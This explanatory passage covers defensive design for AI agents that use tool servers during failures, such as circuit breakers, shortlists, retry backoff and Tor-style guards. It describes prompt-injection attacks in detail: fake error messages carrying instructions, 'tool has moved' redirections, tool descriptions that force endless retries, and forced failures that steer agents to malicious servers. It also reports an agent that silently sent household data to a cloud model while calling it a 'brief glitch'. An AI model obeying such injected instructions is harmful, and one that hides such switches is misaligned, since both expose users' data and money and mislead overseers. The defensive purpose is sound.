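3. **Mark accepted results.** The team finds every result it took from the suspect since it last had good evidence that the server was sound. It flags these results and anything calculated from them.
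4. **Choose a substitute.** It should do the same job, and the team should have checked it before the trouble began.
5. **Settle unfinished actions.** The team finds out whether each interrupted action took effect before any agent repeats it.
6. **Warn other agents.** The warning includes evidence that they can check.

In step 1, it is also safer to start a fresh agent with only the invoice and a list of the steps already completed. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) points out that an agent usually retries with the failed attempt still in its context, which can spoil the next attempt. Text from a malicious server, including any planted instructions, also stays in the context.

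Step 2 is easy for server A because the team never gave it any credentials. It is harder for an intermediary like R1, which could read everything it relayed. The team has to replace every key that passed through R1, even if R1 never changed a rate.

In step 3, deleting all of A's results would be wasteful, since 95 percent of them are correct. The team can compare each result with the central bank's rate for that day. This should reveal the overpayments, which the team can ask its suppliers to return.

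The substitute in step 4 may have the same description as the old server but use different conventions. For example, if A returns dollars per euro (1.10) and its replacement returns euros per dollar (0.909), an agent that multiplies as before pays 9,090 dollars instead of 11,000 on a 10,000-euro invoice. Another server might include a fee in its rate. The team can discover such differences by sending a few identical requests to both servers while the old one still works.

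A substitute also lacks anything the old server had stored. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) studied this loss in 750 switches between language model providers. The new model almost never recalled what the user had said earlier when the router forwarded only the latest message, but it did in 99.2 percent of cases when the router forwarded the whole conversation. This gap follows directly from the design of the two versions, and Pandey and Singh both work for a company that sells such routing. But the same loss occurs when an agent replaces any tool that keeps data between calls, so the agent should keep its own copy of whatever it would need to start again.

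### Payments that may already have happened

If a payment request times out, the payment may or may not have gone through. Repeating the request through another server could pay the supplier twice.

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, observed a related problem in a home-automation network. Three agents controlled lights, switches and other devices by exchanging commands through a shared message service. When the researchers resent an old command, the service accepted it and the command ran again. Such a repeat is harmless if the command switches on a light, but not if it pays an invoice.

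The usual protection against paying twice is to give every payment a unique identifier and have the payment service refuse any identifier it has already processed. This works only if the retry goes to the same service, because a different one has no record of the first attempt. Before moving a payment elsewhere, the team should check its own bank account to see whether the payment went through, because the service it is leaving could report a failure when there wasn't one.

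### Warnings that do harm

A warning can protect other teams from A, but a false one can make them avoid an honest server. Zhan and colleagues accidentally found a more general danger. After they sent a series of forged test messages, the network's coordinating agent began to distrust everything on that channel, including genuine commands from its operator. They had to restore its trust through a separate messaging app. An attacker could therefore disable an agent by sending obvious forgeries, without breaking into anything.

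Agents that receive a warning should treat it as a reason to test the server, and test it sooner if the sender has a good reputation. The sender should sign the warning and include the request, the answer, the time and the route, so that recipients can see whether the answer was wrong and whether the sender reached the server through a dishonest intermediary. The operator should also keep a second channel for emergencies.

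### Rerouting with a graph of tools

Software can switch routes without asking the model. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) describes Self-Healing Router, which chooses tools by finding the lowest-weight path through a graph. Each tool is a point in the graph, and each link between tools has a weight. Links to preferred tools have a weight of 1, and links to backups have a weight of 2.

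The router uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the path with the lowest total weight. Starting from the beginning of the task, the algorithm repeatedly picks the point with the lowest total weight so far among those it hasn't settled, meaning those whose totals aren't yet final. It marks that point's total as final, then checks whether going through the point gives a lower total for the points one link further on. When it settles the goal, it has found the path with the lowest total weight.

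In Bholani's example, an agent has to refund a customer. The normal path runs from the start through the customer records, the payment service Stripe, and email to the goal. Its four links each have a weight of 1, for a total of 4. If Stripe and email both fail, the router sets the weight of every link that touches them to infinity and runs the algorithm again. The path with the lowest total weight now uses the payment service Razorpay and text messages instead, with a total of 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6.

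If only email fails after the refund has gone through, the router continues from that point and sends a text message, without repeating the refund. If no usable path remains, the router prompts the language model to find a lesser goal, such as telling the customer that the refund will be late.

One method therefore covers every combination of failures. Eight tools that can each be up or down have 256 combinations, too many for a programmer to write a fallback for each.

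Bholani compared the router with two alternatives in 19 scenarios from customer support, travel booking and content moderation. One was ReAct, in which a language model decides every step. The other was a fixed workflow, which follows transitions written in advance and has a fallback for each likely single failure.

| Method | Correct outcomes, of 19 | Calls to a model for decisions | Silent failures |
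|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Healing Router | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| ReAct | 19 | 123 | 0 |
| Fixed workflow | 16 | 0 | 3 |

The workflow failed when several tools were down at once. In one scenario, neither email nor text messages worked, so the customer got the refund but no notice of it, and the workflow finished as if nothing had failed.

The tools and the model were simulations with fixed behaviour, so the results show that the switching logic works but give little evidence of how it would perform with real services. Model calls fell from 123 to 9 largely because the router is designed to call the model only in unusual cases. Somebody also has to draw the graph by hand.

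### Why silent sabotage never triggers it

The router reacts to timeouts, error messages and refused connections. When server A returns 1.13 instead of 1.10, none of these occurs, so A keeps its routing cost of 1 and still receives requests. Bholani lists tools that return incorrect data, slow tools and adversarial inputs among the cases the scenarios didn't test.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe et al., 2026) gives some idea of how many faults a router misses if it reacts only to errors and timeouts. The paper draws on problem reports from 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers, classified by a language model. Of the reported faults, 71.2 percent were explicit errors, 9.7 percent were delays or missing replies, and 19.1 percent were silent, meaning that the server returned wrong or malformed content without an error. Such a router could therefore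 respond to roughly four fifths of the reported faults. The true share of silent faults is probably higher, because people can report only what they notice. The study also excluded attacks, and a competent attacker would avoid causing an error.

When Iannillo and colleagues inserted faults in these proportions into 25 tasks, the average task-completion score fell by 60 percent, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters lost at least as large a share of its normal score as one with 20 billion. Differences between the agent frameworks suggested, though on weaker evidence, that how software handles errors matters more than model size. Each task used a single server, so the agents could not switch to another.

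Bholani also proposes replacing the fixed costs with live ones:

cost = base cost × latency × reliability × rate limit × availability

Each factor rises as the tool gets worse. The reliability factor, for instance, depends on the tool's recent error rate. Bholani acknowledges testing none of this. As described, the reliability factor would still miss A's wrong rates because it counts only failed calls. The team could improve it by also counting rates that its own checks judged wrong.

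Live costs would give an attacker a new way to draw traffic to a malicious server. Suppose an honest server has a base cost of 1, a malicious backup has a base cost of 2, and the latency factor is proportional to response time. An attacker who floods the honest server until it takes four times as long to respond raises that server's cost to 4. The router then switches to the malicious server, which is fast, never reports an error and still has a cost of 2.

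### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a software switch that pauses calls to a tool after repeated failures. It has three states:

- **Closed:** calls go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- **Open:** the count has passed a limit, so the breaker blocks all calls for a set time.
- **Half-open:** the time is up, and the breaker lets a test call through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again.

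A circuit breaker's "open" and "closed" states are named after electrical circuits, where current flows only when the circuit is closed. Each server needs its own breaker, so that a fault in one server doesn't block calls to the others. *EffGen* (2026), an agent framework, works this way. It also retries calls after temporary errors and rate limits, but never after a failed login or an invalid request, since the same call would fail again.

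Retrying the same server may be less useful than programmers expect. Iannillo and colleagues compiled a fault mix in which 91.3 percent of faults were permanent, meaning they recurred on every call until somebody fixed them. Public problem reports overstate this share because people tend to report faults they can reproduce. Still, two or three attempts are probably enough before switching to another server.

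Breakers are poor at catching rare faults. Suppose the team adapts its breaker to count wrong rates as failures and sets it to open after three in a row. Server A returns a wrong rate 5% of the time, so the chance that any given three conversions are all wrong is 0.05 cubed, or 1 in 8,000. The breaker would need to count wrong rates over a longer period, such as the last few hundred conversions.

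The half-open test is also too easy for a server that has given wrong answers. A would pass a single test 95 percent of the time, and an attacker who recognised the test would always pass. One successful call is reasonable evidence that an outage is over, but A should have to answer 59 secret probes correctly before it gets real work again. Its share of the work should then grow slowly, much as MeshHeal returns isolated agents to normal work in stages.

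### Whether the alternative is really separate

A backup helps only if it doesn't fail along with the original. In a study published in September 2026, Sohail reported that 65 of the 76 remote MCP servers reachable in June 2025 (85.5 percent) were hosted on Cloudflare's network.

Sohail summarised the concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. Ten equal companies would score 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and a monopoly scores 1. The servers' index was 0.736, well above the 0.25 that counts as highly concentrated.

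The sample exaggerates this concentration. Sohail took 150 of the 179 addresses from Smithery, a company that both lists and hosts servers, and all 56 reachable servers from that list used Smithery's domain. If all 56 were on Cloudflare's network, then so were 9 of the 20 servers from the official registry. The index for those 20 alone would be about 0.275, which still indicates high concentration but is far below 0.736. The data are also nearly a year and a half old.

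The main risk of a shared network is a shared outage. If Cloudflare goes down, A and B may both become unavailable even though different people run them. The shared suppliers and operators that undermine a vote among servers matter just as much here, so the team should check the network, suppliers and operator when it picks a backup.

Outsiders can learn little about the servers themselves. Sohail could scan only seven because 82.9 percent of the sample required a login. None showed signs of poisoned descriptions, but seven is too few to draw conclusions about the rest.

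The team can still look for a shared data source by comparing mistakes. If A and B each get one rate in twenty wrong independently, they will both be wrong on the same request once in 400 conversions on average. If they buy their rates from the same faulty supplier, they could both be wrong on about 20 of those 400. Several shared mistakes are therefore good evidence that B is no substitute for A.

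### How forced failures steer an agent

Suppose an agent picks a server at random from an open list and picks again whenever a call fails. A fraction t of the servers is malicious and always answers. The attacker also makes each call to an honest server fail with probability d.

On any attempt, the agent gets an answer from a malicious server with probability t and from an honest one with probability (1 − t)(1 − d). If neither happens, it draws again with the same odds. The probability that the answer it finally gets comes from a malicious server is therefore

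t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − d))

With t = 0.1 and d = 0.8, an attacker who runs 10 percent of the servers supplies 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36 percent, of the answers.

| Malicious servers | No forced failures | Half of honest calls fail | 80% fail | 95% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4% | 9% | 29% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |
| 25% | 25% | 40% | 63% | 87% |

The payment team has only three servers to choose from: A, B and C. If C is malicious and 80 percent of calls to A and B fail, 71 percent of the team's rates will come from C.

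A dishonest intermediary can cause such failures without using extra resources, by dropping requests to A and B and forwarding those to C. The team can detect this by trying A and B through R2. Attacks from outside can also require few resources. The Tor Project's *New Tor Denial of Service Attacks and Defenses* describes a flaw, found in 2014, that let an attacker remotely crash other people's machines by using up 10 to 100 bytes of their memory for each byte of bandwidth the attacker used.

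An attacker can sometimes make an honest server seem to fail without touching it. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) tested a tool that opens a database connection. The tool's description included an instruction to always call a second tool immediately afterwards, which cancelled the connection, so every attempt failed and the agent retried endlessly. To the agent, the database would have looked broken. Before leaving a server, the team should therefore send it one plain request from ordinary software, which doesn't read the tool descriptions.

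### What anonymity networks learned

In *Denial of service or denial of security?*, Borisov, Danezis and colleagues (2007) showed that attacks on reliability also weaken anonymity in networks that hide who is talking to whom, because every message that has to be resent gives the attacker another chance to attack.

Tor, the best-known of these networks, sends traffic through three relays, which are machines run by volunteers. An attacker who controls the relays at both ends can match the timing of the traffic and link a user to a website. Suppose an attacker runs a fifth of the relays and users choose relays at random. The attacker then controls both ends of 4 percent of connections (0.2²). If its relays break every connection they take part in unless they control both ends, the only connections that survive are this 4 percent and the 51 percent that contain no hostile relay (0.8³). The attacker's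 share of the surviving connections is about 7 percent (0.04 / (0.04 + 0.512)), nearly double its original share, and it gains this without attacking any honest relays.

This risk grows as a user makes more connections. The Tor Project's *Tor Guard Specification* calculates that if an attacker sees a fraction F of all connections, it will see at least one of a user's C connections with probability 1 − (1 − F)^C. At F = 0.01, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one of a user's 100 connections, and with enough connections it eventually sees at least one from every user.

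Tor defends against forced switching by rarely changing entry points. Each user's software picks a few entry relays, called guards, and keeps them for months. If the guards are honest, an attacker can't get a hostile relay into the first position by forcing the user to reconnect. *The move to two guard nodes* (Perry, 2018) records that Tor went from three guards to one in 2014 to limit the number of places from which anyone could watch a user. It proposed using two, a change Tor has since made.

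The rules in Tor Project's *The algorithm* cover what happens when a guard stops answering:

1. The software keeps a list of candidate guards in a fixed order and treats the first few as primary.
2. It uses a primary guard whenever one is reachable.
3. It marks a guard that fails as unreachable only for a while, then tries it again.
4. It goes further down the list only when all the primary guards seem to be down. Before it uses a lower-ranked guard for real traffic, it makes sure that none of the better ones has come back.

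An attacker who sets up a new relay would have to make a user go through the whole existing list before the software would consider the new relay. Tor Project's *Appendices* suggests three primary guards, at most 60 candidates and a lifetime of 120 days. The software waits a random time between attempts to reach a failed primary guard, starting at about 30 seconds and growing to as much as six hours.

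The payment team can copy this with a fixed shortlist of servers that it checked in advance. Suppose 10 percent of servers are malicious and the team picks three at random. The chance that all three are honest is 0.9³, or 73 percent. If they are, an attacker who forces failures can only cause delay. An agent that picks from the whole list each time will eventually reach a malicious server, even if most servers are honest.

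The remaining 27 percent of teams have at least one malicious server on their list, and an attacker could make them switch to it. A fixed list suits tool servers even better than it suits Tor, because the payment team can keep probing its servers and remove a bad one, while a Tor user can hardly tell that a guard is hostile.

Tor, however, depends on a central authority. Nine servers vote every hour on the official list of relays, and their addresses are written into the Tor software, according to Luo, Bhat and colleagues in *Attacking and Improving the Tor Directory Protocol*. Tor Project's *Outline* calls these servers "semi-trusted" and discourages users from replacing them. They also decide which relays may become guards. In 2011, they required at least eight days since the relay first appeared, a minimum speed and 98 percent uptime, according to Dingledine's *Better guard rotation parameters*.

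Agents that pick servers from an open registry have no filter against malicious ones. If false identities make up 90 percent of the registry, a random shortlist of three has only a one in a thousand chance of containing no malicious servers. Keeping to a shortlist stops an attacker from exploiting failures, but the team has to fill the list with honest servers itself.

### When the failing server suggests the next step

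A malicious server can also fail on purpose and tell the agent how to respond. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with 2,000 attacks that used real, running tools. Two kinds of attack depend on how the model recovers from a failure.

In a **false error** attack, the tool returns a fake error message with instructions that the agent must supposedly follow to get its result. On average, the models followed the attacker's instructions in 39.21 percent of cases. The rate was 1.31 percent for GPT-5 and 85.25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1.

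In a **tool transfer**, the tool replies that it is no longer available and names a replacement, which the attacker also controls. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a replacement tool that asked for unnecessary information, such as the model's name. The combined attack succeeded in 53.75 percent of cases on average, but in 75 percent with GPT-5 and 87.5 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

GPT-5's two results are very far apart, possibly because "run this command to fix the error" looks like an attack, while "this tool has moved" looks like ordinary maintenance. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

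Zhang and colleagues also tried a defence that used a separate model to look for risky tool use. It lowered the average success rate across all twelve kinds of attack from 40.35 to 28.69 percent. But it also lowered the share of user tasks completed from 56.50 to 48.91 percent, because it blocked some calls the tasks needed.

A simple rule should work better against tool transfer: ordinary software chooses the substitute from the shortlist, ignoring any server's suggestion. A suggested replacement may be genuine, since honest operators do replace old tools, but it should pass the same checks as any other new server before an agent uses it.

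### Fallbacks with weaker protection

Even a fallback that hasn't been compromised can be the wrong place to send data. One agent in the home-automation network ran on a phone with a local model, which kept household data off the internet. Zhan and colleagues sent it 109 kilobytes of sensor readings, more than the model could process. The agent's software automatically passed the work, along with the data, to a commercial model in the cloud.

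Nobody received notice of the switch. The agent reported only a "brief glitch", and its messages to the other agents looked normal. The researchers discovered the switch by recording the network traffic. An attacker who wants to get data out of a protected system could therefore overload the protected part and wait for the fallback.

To prevent this, the shortlist should state which data each server may receive. If no permitted server is available, the request should fail visibly. The software should also record every switch, including successful ones, where people will see it.

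Zhan and colleagues also measured how long a switch can leave an agent out of contact. When they turned off the phone's wireless connection, the agent took 35.7 seconds to reconnect through a backup cable. During that time, it could neither receive commands nor send records of what it had done, so an agent shouldn't start a payment during such a gap. Nearly all the delay came from the network software, since reconnecting to the message service took about 9 milliseconds. The backup was a developer's debugging link, so a phone that switched to mobile data would probably reconnect faster.

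### Overload when everyone switches at once

If server A stops working, every agent that used it needs another server at once. Pandey and Singh tested 100 conversations that switched together to a backup provider that limited requests. Each conversation retried at a fixed interval, and the retries alone kept the backup unavailable until the whole system failed.

*FailureAtlas* (2026) includes a simulation of this case with 100 agents switching at once and a limit of 15 requests a minute. If each agent retries once a second, together they send 6,000 requests a minute, or 400 times the limit.

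The standard remedy is exponential backoff with jitter. After each failure, an agent doubles its maximum wait, for example from 1 second to 2, 4 and then 8, and retries at a random moment within that time. Doubling reduces the number of requests, and the random choice stops the agents from all retrying at once. This solved the problem in Pandey and Singh's tests. Backoff doesn't add capacity, though, so at 15 requests a minute, 100 agents will still need nearly seven minutes to get one answer each.

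Retries also multiply along a route. If the agent, the router and the tool server each make up to three attempts at the next step, one request can become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) argues that operators should study retries across the whole chain of services, because circuit breakers respond only after an overload has begun. It describes retry budgets, which cap the share of traffic that can be retries. It is also sensible to let only one program on the route retry, preferably the agent's own software, which can check whether an action is safe to repeat.

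Overload makes it easier for an attacker to force failures. The attacker may need to disable only server A, because the agents that switch to B may overload it, and B's failures then push them towards C. Keeping agents spread across several servers in normal times reduces this danger, because fewer of them have to move at once.

### Oscillation

Agents can also swing back and forth between two servers. Suppose 150 agents each send one request a minute, and servers B and C can each handle 100 requests a minute. If 75 agents use each server, both can keep up. But if every agent goes to whichever server was faster in the last minute, all 150 may choose B. B then slows down, so they all move to C a minute later and then back again, always overloading one server while the other is idle.

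The live costs that Bholani proposes could lead to this if many agents used them, because each agent would compute a new path for every request from the same recent measurements. Bholani tested only one agent and left coordination between agents to later work.

The solution is to make agents switch less readily. An agent can switch only when another server is better by a clear margin, say 30 percent, and then stay for a minimum time. It can also switch only with a certain probability, so that a small difference in speed moves a few agents at a time. Lowering the weights on suspect links only after many successful deliveries similarly limits switching.

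### Switching fast or slowly

Each further conversion through server A costs the team 15 dollars on average, because one in twenty goes wrong by 300 dollars. If A began to get every rate wrong, each conversion would cost 300 dollars. These losses are a reason to switch servers quickly. But where bad servers are rare, most single alarms are false, and attackers can easily steer an agent that switches at the first sign of trouble.

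The team can avoid much of this conflict by quickly dropping a server but taking longer to trust a new one. Holding one doubtful payment delays it by only seconds, and switching to a server already on the shortlist is also fairly safe. Adding an unknown server during a failure is more dangerous, because an attacker may want the team to do that.

| What the team sees | What it does at once | What has to happen before it reverses this |
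|---|---|---|
| One doubtful rate from A | Holds that payment and asks B | A's rate agrees with B's and the central bank's |
| Several timeouts from A | Opens A's circuit breaker and uses B | Test calls succeed, and A's share of the work grows gradually |
| Repeated wrong rates traced to A | Removes A and carries out all six steps | A's operator explains the fault, and A passes 59 secret probes |
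| A, B and C all fail together | Holds payments, tries other routes and alerts a person | A listed server recovers, or a new one passes the checks for first use |

When every listed server fails, waiting often costs less than switching to an unknown server. Suppose the team instead used the first server to answer from an open registry, where a tenth of the servers were malicious and an attacker was making 80 percent of honest calls fail. The team would have a 36 percent chance of picking a malicious server. If that server added 300 dollars to each invoice, the expected loss would be about 107 dollars per payment, whereas most invoices can wait an hour at no cost.

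Some tasks can't wait. An agent that controls a heating system in winter may have to accept a less trusted server, and should then limit what that server can change. Before anything fails, the team should decide which tasks can wait, because an attacker may be creating the urgency during a failure.
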